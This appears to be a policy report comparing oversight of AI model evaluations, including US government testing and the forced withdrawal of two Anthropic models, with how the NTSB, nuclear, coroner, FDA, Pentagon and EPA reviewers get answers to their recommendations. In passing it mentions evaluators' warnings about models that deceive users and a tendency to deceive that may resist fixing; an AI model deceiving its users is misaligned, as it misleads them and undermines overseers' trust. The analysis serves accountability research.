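Officials had until August 1 to design the framework for these voluntary reviews. They met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of September 10. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

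Keeping the tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the follow-up procedure secret. The government could disclose who sees a finding, how long a developer has to respond and whether anyone tests the model again without revealing the test questions.

### Export controls and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. A Lawfare article on the administration's new approach to AI licensing, *The Many Open Questions...* (2026), describes this episode and a milder one, in which OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

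Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and people. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, administers many of them through its Bureau of Industry and Security. CAISI's testers can only report that a model is dangerous, but other officials under the same commerce secretary can restrict the model. This gives developers a reason to take a warning from CAISI more seriously than the same warning from METR, though neither can block a release.

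This arrangement has drawbacks. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, so they suit findings about hacking or weapons much better than findings about a model that deceives its users. A developer that fears losing a product may also volunteer less information to government testers.

A withdrawal also doesn't count as a developer response. The models returned after 19 days, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic retrained them, added safeguards, limited who could use them, or simply persuaded officials that the danger was smaller than they had thought. An outsider would need the government's finding and Anthropic's answer to know which happened.

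### Is this licensing?

The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The best argument for this view is that a developer can't comfortably refuse a voluntary review by a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its models. The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the point more cautiously in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calling the order "voluntary in form" but noting that it sets up classified NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period before release.

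Two events that September fit this view: Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos 5.1, and the news that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

The administration says it has not created a licence. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. That is accurate about the order, which does not make it illegal to release a model without approval. Anthropic also had to withdraw its models, which implies that it had been able to release them. A few interventions in one year show that the government can stop a release when it wants to, but not that every developer needs its permission.

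The public would learn more under a formal licensing system, because a licensing authority normally publishes its criteria and gives reasons when it refuses an application. The applicant can usually appeal as well. Currently, the government can pressure a developer to delay or limit a model without publishing the finding, the developer's reply or the conditions for release.

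## What happens in other fields when a safety body can only recommend?

No US law requires an AI developer to respond to an evaluator's concerns. Some older safety bodies, like AI evaluators, can only make recommendations, but many of the organisations they advise must reply in writing, and the replies are often public.

The figures on these replies are easy to misread because accepting a recommendation, implementing it and verifying it are different. Accepting means the recipient agrees to follow the recommendation, implementing means the recipient does so, and verifying means someone else checks the result. METR did some verification for gpt-oss when it compared OpenAI's finished paper with what METR had asked for.

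| Body | Who has to answer | Deadline | Who decides that the matter is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | The transportation secretary, by law; others on request | 90 days | The safety board |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US) | The energy secretary, by law | 45 days after publication | The safety board |
| Coroners (England and Wales) | Any recipient, by law | 56 days | Nobody |
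| Oversight Board (Meta) | Meta, by its own agreement | 60 days | The Oversight Board rates Meta's progress |
| Google Project Zero | Nobody | 90 days, then publication | Project Zero, usually once a fix is out |

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't ground an aircraft or change a regulation. "We can only make recommendations", it tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

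When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to respond formally in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department accepts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the response in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary must also send Congress a yearly report on refusals and unfinished work, with an explanation for each missed deadline.

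The NTSB also sends recommendations to manufacturers, railway companies and state governments, which do not have this duty. It asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. If a recipient never replies, the NTSB can close the recommendation with a status that shows it received no reply.

The NTSB's staff assess each recipient's reply to a recommendation and propose a status, which the board members then approve, so recipients don't judge their own responses. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the board closes a recommendation as "reconsidered" if the recipient convinces it that the proposed action would not work or might create other problems. It closes a recommendation as "unacceptable" when the board has no more evidence to offer and concludes that further discussion would not change the recipient's position.

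But the grade depends largely on what the recipient reports. A recommendation is graded "acceptable action" when the recipient's response indicates that it has completed the work and that the work complies with the recommendation. For example, a seaplane crash in Washington state killed ten people in 2022 after a part of the tail controls came apart. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the agency closed three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, in April 2026, after the company had rewritten its maintenance manual and warned operators about unapproved seals. The NTSB can read the new manual, but it can close the recommendation without finding out whether mechanics follow it.

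The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they are still complying, according to the board's *Recommendation Statuses*. A survey is weaker than an inspection, but it could reveal that a company had gone back to its old practice.

### What the NTSB's 82% leaves out

The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 1,143 were open at the end of September 2025.

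A lifetime total like this is almost useless for judging how recipients behave now. If recipients had refused all 113 recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable in 2025, the 82% would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Such a narrow range suggests that these figures are also running totals.

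The recent figures also look better than they should, because they count only closed recommendations. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures, a success rate of 90%. But the NTSB usually keeps a recommendation open while it still hopes to change the recipient's mind, so many refusals never reach the calculation. This table, taken from the same report, covers the three transport regulators with the most unresolved disagreements:

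| Regulator | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |

If only closed recommendations are counted, the highway and railway regulators both scored 100%. The whole Transportation Department and the Coast Guard together had 197 open recommendations with responses the NTSB classed as unacceptable. The NTSB uses that status both for refusals and for recipients that are acting too slowly, so not all 197 were refusals.

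Journalists' counts are much less favorable than the 82% figure. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that the NTSB had either closed as unacceptable, or replaced after another crash, nearly 25% of its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000. That figure doesn't measure refusals alone, because the regulator did not necessarily refuse the recommendations that were replaced.

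The NTSB's website lists 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for 2025, rather than 113 and 12, with no explanation for the difference. The success rate is about 90% on either set of figures, so the discrepancy matters less than the missing refusals. The annual report also gives two totals for new recommendations, 131 and 302, probably because the larger one counts a recommendation once for each recipient.

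Some recommendations are also much easier to adopt than others. After an anchor damaged an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems, which it did in March 2025. After the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, the NTSB asked the county's emergency agency to revise its plans. The agency cannot give other responders orders, so its new plan only recommends that any train cargo list the agency obtains go immediately to the commanders at the scene. The NTSB correctly counts this recommendation as fully implemented, but in the total, the plan and the bulletin each count as much as a new regulation.

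The NTSB's response to the midair collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows the same difference within one case. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and its annual report credits the transportation secretary with acting on them immediately. Its final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. An adviser without power over the recipient can still complain in public and list what remains undone, as the NTSB's chairwoman did six months later. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) wrote that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". She credited Congress with significant steps but noted that it had left for its August recess without passing a final bill.

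### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons sites and also regulates their safety, much as an AI developer both builds a model and decides whether it is safe to release. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to advise the department from outside. The board can't issue regulations or fines. But the law that created it was designed so that the department could not easily dismiss its advice, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress.)

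The procedure is the most demanding of the five. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* and the Department of Energy (2026), in a report to Congress, describe the steps:

1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
3. Within 45 days the secretary must accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and publish the answer. The board can allow up to 45 days more.
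4. If the secretary accepts any of it, the department has another 90 days to produce an implementation plan. It can take 45 days more if it notifies Congress and the board.
5. The department must complete the plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress.

If the board believes a danger is imminent or severe, its recommendation goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it and must give Congress the reasons. Weapons production can still take priority over the board's advice. If the secretary finds that the budget makes following a recommendation impracticable, or that following it would affect the required stockpile of nuclear weapons, the secretary must report this to the president and Congress.

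The department's own report shows how far apart acceptance and implementation can be. It covers three recommendations that the department had accepted at least in part:

- **Hazards at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas.** The board issued the recommendation in February 2019. The department reported in January 2024 that it had finished the work, but the board asked for a briefing on whether the work had been effective before it closed the recommendation in January 2025, almost six years after issuing it.
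- **The department's nuclear safety rules.** The department had completed 11 of 17 milestones by the autumn of 2024. It has since paused work on its standards because of presidential executive orders. The board issued this recommendation in February 2020, and the secretary's final decision and reasons are in a report to Congress by the Department of Energy (2021) dated 20 months later.
- **Moving radioactive material within a site.** The board issued this recommendation, its most recent, in January 2024, after finding that the Los Alamos laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going over a cliff. The department agreed on six pieces of work and had sent the board one of them in August 2025.

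The Pantex case comes closest to verification, because the board did not treat finished work as proof that the danger was gone. But the department itself reviewed whether the work had been effective, and the board closed the recommendation after hearing the results.

The board can also follow up after a refusal. When the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, the board required it to report every year on its safety improvements there. The department sent a report in May 2025 but missed the next one, due in April 2026.

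In a July 2026 letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) described its problems with access as the most significant in its history. In six months the Department of Energy had refused eight requests for access, some of them to meetings and reports that the board's staff had long been able to see. The department had answered three of the board's reporting requirements and had met none of the commitments in its implementation plans that were due or overdue. The board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. In April it had asked the secretary how the department would resolve these problems, and it had received no reply.

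The department's account, published two months earlier, is much more favourable. It lists more than 3,000 documents supplied in response to 181 requests, along with completed responses to 13 of the board's reporting requirements. Both accounts may be accurate, since the department's covers the year to September 2025 and the board's covers the first half of 2026. Anyone who read only the department's report would not have learned about the refusals. The refusals had not ended by November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

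The board has also lost most of its members. The president appoints them, and only one of the five seats has been filled since October 2025, as Nuclear News reported in *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The board loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year with fewer than three members, which The Spokesman-Review expected to happen by January 2026. Patricia Lee was still the only member named on the board's letterhead in July, so the board can presumably no longer issue new recommendations, although the law still requires the secretary to answer them.

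### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds a danger that could kill someone else, the coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to whoever may have the power to act. The recipient, which can be a person, company, council or government department, must reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The reply must either describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

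Reports and replies are public unless there is a compelling reason to restrict them. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026) gives two reasons for publishing them. Justice should be open, and outsiders need the documents to spot patterns and see that "any promises of change" are enforced.

Nobody has the job of enforcing the promises that organisations make in reply to a coroner's report. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* points out that the coroner has no further role after issuing a report and that no other body checks the replies. A hospital can promise new training, miss its own deadline and hear nothing more from the coroner. This system produces a public answer more reliably than anything in AI, but it has no official measure of how many of the promised changes recipients made.

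Missing replies aren't easy to count. Researchers have compared the dates of replies on the judiciary's website with the 56-day limit for replying, and counted any reply missing from the site as overdue. That method can't distinguish recipients who never replied from those whose replies the Chief Coroner had not published.

The Chief Coroner now keeps a better list, based on confirmation from coroners' offices that no reply has arrived. Ashfords' *Dodging the 'badge of dishonour'* (2025) reports that the first list, published in January 2025, named 37 bodies that had failed to respond in 2024, 17 of them in healthcare. The Chief Coroner has described the list as a "badge of dishonour". It was meant to be annual but now comes out every six months. The latest edition of the Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), from June 30, covers replies due in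 the previous six months. One of its first entries is a report sent to a government purchasing agency and to NHS England, whose guidance explains the 56-day rule.

A list of missing replies isn't enough to calculate a response rate, which also requires the number of replies due. The list also doesn't show whether the replies received were serious or only offered condolences. But being listed is a penalty for not replying, and AI evaluators usually can't impose one.

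### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the closest of the five to AI evaluation, because a private technology company, Meta, created it and agreed to respond to it. The Board has reviewed Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020, and Meta funds it through a trust. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It doesn't have to follow the Board's policy recommendations, but it has agreed to respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

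The Oversight Board separates recommendations that published information shows Meta has implemented from those that Meta says it has implemented, or already follows, without publishing evidence. The NTSB's figures do not clearly separate the two. The Board's other categories cover partial implementation, progress and refusals, including cases where Meta changed the recommendation into something else and responded to that instead.

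Outsiders can see some of the changes a company makes in response to recommendations, but not others. If the Oversight Board asks Meta to tell people which rule their post broke, anyone whose post is removed can see whether Meta does it. If the Board asks Meta to change its internal instructions to the people who review posts, outsiders may have only Meta's word that it did. Combining both kinds of change in one adoption rate means accepting Meta's word as proof. Outsiders may likewise have only an AI developer's word that it retrained a model, as Anthropic reported doing with Claude Opus 4.

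Meta's duty is also only as durable as Meta's agreement to it. No regulator can fine the company for a late or evasive answer.

### Google Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and reports them privately to the company responsible. The company has 90 days to release a fix, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero normally publishes the technical details, which puts customers at risk and embarrasses the company. If it fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that customers can install the update.

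Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 flaws to companies under the 90-day rule. Google said in 2022 that the companies had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and declined to fix 14 (3.7%). The other 11 were still unfixed, including three that had not reached the deadline. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

These figures are old, but they are better evidence of change than the NTSB's, because a fix for a software flaw is a specific piece of code that other researchers can examine. The figures don't show that the deadline caused the fixes. Most of the flaws were in products from companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google, which have large security teams and would have fixed many of them anyway. A flaw in a program is also usually easier to fix than a country's railway regulations.

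A fix can also be incomplete. Maddie Stone of Project Zero examined 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. An AI developer could likewise block the attack an evaluator demonstrated but leave similar attacks working.

### Which of these rules could apply to an AI developer?

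A duty to answer in writing can apply to private companies as well as public authorities. Companies that receive coroners' reports already have one, and Meta accepted one voluntarily. An AI developer could do the same by agreeing to state, within a set time, whether it accepts all, part or none of each recommendation, and why. OpenAI did roughly this for three of the gpt-oss recommendations it declined. A general warning, such as Apollo Research's about an early Claude Opus 4, would be harder to answer this way until someone turned it into a list of recommendations.

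The deadlines would need to be shorter for AI developers. Ninety days is reasonable for a railway regulation, but Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 about two months after UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5. A developer with 90 days to answer could often reply that it had already replaced the model. The NTSB has a status for recommendations that events have overtaken. An AI evaluator might often have to use a similar status unless its recommendations also applied to the developer's later models.

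The NTSB decides when its recommendations are closed, and it can keep a case open for decades. An AI evaluator could do the same only if it were still working with the developer. Apollo's assessment of Opus 4 covered one snapshot of the model, and its current stay at OpenAI is due to last four months. An evaluator whose contract has ended can still read what the developer publishes, but it can't ask for the evidence behind it.

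Publishing the answers is harder to carry over to AI. The transportation and energy secretaries answer in public because they are public officials and the law requires it, with an exception for classified information. An AI developer has trade secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe a weakness it hasn't fixed. But coroners' reports show that a private company's answer can be public when a public authority asked the question. METR and Apollo are private organisations working under contract with the developer, so they can publish an answer only if the contract allows it.

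The steps above the energy secretary depend most on the recipient being part of a government. The president can overrule a cabinet secretary, and Congress can question one and cut the department's budget. An AI company has a board of directors above its chief executive, and Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both can receive an evaluator's objection, but neither has to publish its reasons for rejecting one.

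Project Zero's method works without public authority or a duty on companies to respond, but it requires the freedom to publish. Its researchers usually study software that anyone can obtain, and they have no contract with the developer that could stop them from publishing. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement can't threaten to publish after 90 days. Evaluators have more freedom with a released model, particularly under the EU code, which normally lets a developer delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Even then, a deadline works better for a weakness in a filter than for a tendency to deceive, which a developer may be unable to remove in 90 days even if publication would embarrass it. Deadlines work worst for open-weight models, because publishing a way to misuse one helps attackers, and the developer can't fix the copies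 they already have.

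## What happens when advisers object before a product is approved?

AI evaluators test a model before release, when the developer can still hold it back, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board makes its recommendations after a crash and coroners write their reports after a death. Three kinds of review in the United States also come before the decision: outside experts vote on new drugs, a Pentagon office reports on new weapons, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on other agencies' projects. In each case, other officials decide and can reject the advice.

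### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

A company can't sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before deciding, the FDA can convene an advisory committee, a panel of independent medical and scientific experts with some patient, community and industry representatives. The law opens these meetings to the public, so outsiders can hear the objections before the agency decides, and sometimes see trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The members usually vote on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

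*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared (88%).

That figure makes the committees look more influential than they may be. They supported most of the new drugs they reviewed, so an agency that approved every new drug without looking at the votes would have agreed with them 71% of the time (147 of 207). What the FDA did after an unfavorable vote is more informative, and the answer depends on how long one waits:

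| New drugs | Approved within a year of the vote | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted in favor | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Committee voted against | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that its advisers supported, and had approved eight that they opposed. By November 2022 the numbers were five and 20. (The totals are smaller in the last column because Daval and colleagues left out votes that a committee later replaced.)

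Studies disagree about whether the FDA is more or less cautious than its advisers, probably because they followed cases for different lengths of time. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. It found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time and was usually the more cautious side when they disagreed, but Daval and colleagues point out that it followed each case for only a year.

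Newer counts give similar rates of agreement. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings and reports that the FDA's action matched the committee's recommendation in 75 (85.2%). About half the voters were temporary members, so the paper also tests the suspicion that the FDA picks panels that will agree with it. The FDA's action matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' majority in 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The firm 3D Communications found 86% agreement on drugs, biological products and devices from 2017 to 2022, with six approvals after a negative vote, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare*.

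### Whether the advisers get a second look

Among the drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. In nearly two years a company can run another trial, and the new results might have persuaded the committee too, so the FDA was not simply overruling its advisers in many of the late approvals.

The FDA usually didn't ask its advisers to vote again before approving a drug they had opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 26 drugs after an initial vote against them. Six of them had gone back for a second vote, and the advisers supported all six, but the other 20 were approved without one. Apollo Research likewise didn't get a second look at Claude Opus 4.

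*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, interprets the pattern as the FDA avoiding another advisory meeting before a controversial reversal to protect its reputation. The counts can't establish that motive. The agency may instead skip a meeting because it takes a lot of time and effort, and because good new data leave it with nothing to ask.

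Advisory committees voted that the FDA should wait for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available. The FDA has also been stricter than its advisers, asking for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after a committee voted to keep them on the market.

The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee at all, and it now does so less often. It referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. An agreement rate covers only the drugs that reached a committee, so it would stay just as high if the FDA stopped consulting advisers about the cases where it expected trouble. Nobody has shown that the FDA does this, but a high agreement rate is not very reassuring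 when the decision-maker chooses which cases advisers see, as AI developers also do.

### Aducanumab

The best-known recent case of overruling is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. A committee considered it in November 2020, and ten of the 11 members voted against it. The FDA approved it in June 2021, and several members resigned in protest, as the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* recounts. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, told The New York Times that it "might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory. (Kesselheim later worked with Daval on the study of committee votes. He had a stake in the subject, but anyone can check the votes and approval dates.)

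The FDA published its reasons for approving aducanumab. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on indirect evidence of benefit while it runs another trial. Aducanumab reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had voted on whether the trials showed that the drug worked, but the FDA later based its decision on whether clearing plaques was a good enough substitute, which the committee had not voted on.

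The FDA's explanation might be sound, but the advisers had no chance to test it in public, which makes this overruling more awkward than a plain disagreement about the evidence. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so that trial will never settle who was right.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after reports that the people buying weapons had conflicts of interest when they oversaw the testing. The office belongs to the Pentagon but is separate from the officials who run weapons programmes. The Pentagon normally buys a new weapon in small batches first, which it calls low-rate production, and the office's report comes before the move to full-rate production. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the steps for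 major programmes:

1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding. Operational testing can't start before that.
2. Ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. The manufacturer's employees normally can't take part in the test.
3. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. Effective means that the weapon does its job. Suitable covers matters such as reliability, maintenance and safety.
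4. The defense secretary and the defense committees of Congress receive the report with exactly the same content. The secretary may attach comments.
5. Only after the committees have the report may the Pentagon make its final decision on full-rate production.

The Pentagon has to wait for the director's report, but it can proceed even if the report is unfavorable. The director still has two advantages that METR lacked when it evaluated GPT-5. The defense secretary can't change the director's report before it goes to Congress, whereas OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's text. The director can also refuse to approve a weak test plan, so the Pentagon can't rush the testing and then present the result as a pass.

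The evidence on the effect of unfavorable reports is old and rather discouraging. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) reviewed six weapons and found that the Pentagon's operational test office had had "minimal impact on major production decisions". GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 more systems and concluded that the office could not ensure that only proven weapons reached the full-rate production decision. The office did improve testing, and in eight of the 13 cases it secured more tests than the armed service had planned. In five cases it reached a different conclusion from the service's.

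A finding can also limit how the military uses a weapon system that it buys anyway. The office insisted on testing whether paratroopers could jump safely from C-17 transport aircraft flying in close formation. The tests confirmed limitations, and the Army had still not approved mass jumps from that formation when GAO wrote its report. Similarly, an AI developer could release a model without the function that worried an evaluator.

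By the time of the full-rate decision, stopping production may no longer be realistic. The office reported on the F-35 fighter in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the new status "in some ways moot" because the factories were already working near capacity. The office's acting director said the programme was working on the office's findings, according to Seapower's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production*. The report covered one version of the aircraft's software, with an annex on tests of a newer one. An AI evaluator that tests a snapshot of a model has the same difficulty, because the model can change after the snapshot is taken.

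### What the Pentagon's tests revealed about repairs

The office has also measured whether programmes repair known faults before it tests them, which nobody has done for AI models. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers the 48 programmes that underwent operational testing in fiscal 2014. Thirty-three had problems serious enough to hurt the director's assessment, and 25 of those had at least one problem that was known before testing.

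Eleven programmes met known suitability problems again in their main or follow-on operational tests. Eight of the 11 had already put in a fix for at least one such problem, and six had tested the fix. This suggests that some fixes had not worked, although a programme may have had several problems and repaired only some of them. The numbers are small, as the director acknowledged, but they are a good reason not to rely solely on a developer's own check of a repair.

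### The 2025 cuts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times reported in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) that he cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

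Published figures for the size of the cut vary. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts that total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By those figures, the office had lost about half its civilian posts by January. Military Times gave 82 civilians before the cuts. A critical letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gave 126 and did not mention the partial recovery.

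The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for the drop, so the staff cuts don't explain all of it. Warren's letter quotes GAO passages in which the remaining staff said they had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they didn't know. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The cuts threaten the record of what is wrong with a weapon, since the office could never stop a bad one by itself.

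Weapons programs can also bypass the office through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster way for the Pentagon to buy weapons. GAO raised the concern that the armed services might be using it to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list.

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry has some merit, because many harmless details can add up to something useful. But the Pentagon had published these reports for years, so adversaries could already have copies of the old ones. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were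 still on the site on August 17, though no longer linked, and posted its own copies.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the secretary to request enough funding for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren argues in her letter that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement.

### EPA's comments on other agencies' projects

Before a federal agency approves a major project such as a highway or a mine, the National Environmental Policy Act normally requires it to write an environmental impact statement. The agency in charge, called the lead agency, publishes a draft, takes comments and then publishes a final version. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Policy review*, requires EPA to review these statements and publish written comments. If EPA finds a project unsatisfactory for public health, welfare or the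 environment, it must publish that finding and refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, which is part of the White House.

EPA used to rate each draft environmental impact statement. The ratings let people who would never read the technical comments see how worried EPA was, and they were harder to play down than a long letter. EPA dropped them during President Trump's first term. NRDC's *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* objected that communities near a project would now have to search the comments for the warning. NRDC is an environmental advocacy group, but the point is hard to dispute.

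A referral is the strongest step EPA can take, but it does not stop the project. EPA's *Referrals to the Council on Environmental Quality* (2026) tells staff to first try every reasonable way of settling the matter with the lead agency. Staff aim to send the referral within 25 days of the notice that the final statement is available. In its letter, EPA asks the lead agency to wait until the council has acted, but the agency can refuse. EPA may also recommend further study, an alternative or abandoning the project.

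According to NRDC, the memo that ended the ratings called such referrals "rare". They could be rare because agencies fix the worst problems once EPA complains, or because EPA avoids fights it expects to lose.

*Clean Air Act Section 309 and National Environmental Policy Act Section 102(2)(C)* (Fotouhi, 2026), a June 2026 memo from EPA's deputy administrator, gave staff narrower instructions. It told them to keep to matters covered by environmental statutes and to avoid "any assertions of supervisory authority". It also states that EPA may choose not to comment on an action, which seems inconsistent with its description of section 309 as requiring EPA to review and comment.

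Two of Fotouhi's other instructions affect whether an outsider can trace a change. The first is that EPA's letters should acknowledge what the lead agency changed in response to EPA's recommendations. This would put the reviewer's own account of the changes on the public record, which AI evaluators seldom get to do. The second is that comments on a final statement should focus on significant new impacts that emerged after the draft. A reviewer who follows this instruction may say little about an old problem that the lead agency left alone.

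### Who decides, and who has to explain

| Adviser | Who decides | Reasons for overruling | Does the adviser see the final version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | The FDA publishes its reviews of new drugs it approves, but not a point-by-point reply | Seldom, if the evidence changes after the vote |
| Pentagon test office | A senior Pentagon official | The defense secretary may comment to Congress but need not | It assesses the weapon before full production, but the design can change later |
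| EPA | The lead agency | The lead agency must take the comments seriously | It reviews the final statement, not the finished project |
| Most AI evaluators | The developer | None required | Often not |

None of the three procedures entitles the adviser to a written answer to each objection, so they are weaker than the NTSB's procedure on that point. But they do more to ensure that someone other than the decision-maker knows about the objection. The public can watch an FDA committee vote, Congress gets the Pentagon report before the decision, and EPA has to publish its comments, whereas an AI developer can often keep an evaluator's objection to itself.

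The larger difference is that a public body decides whether to approve a drug. It was the FDA, which had no sales to gain, that overruled the committee on aducanumab, and Biogen, the drug's maker, had no power to do so. An AI developer that rejects an evaluator's advice is judging for itself whether a delay is necessary, even though it would lose money from that delay. The FDA's 88% agreement with its advisers is therefore a poor guide to how often a developer would follow advice that would lose it money.

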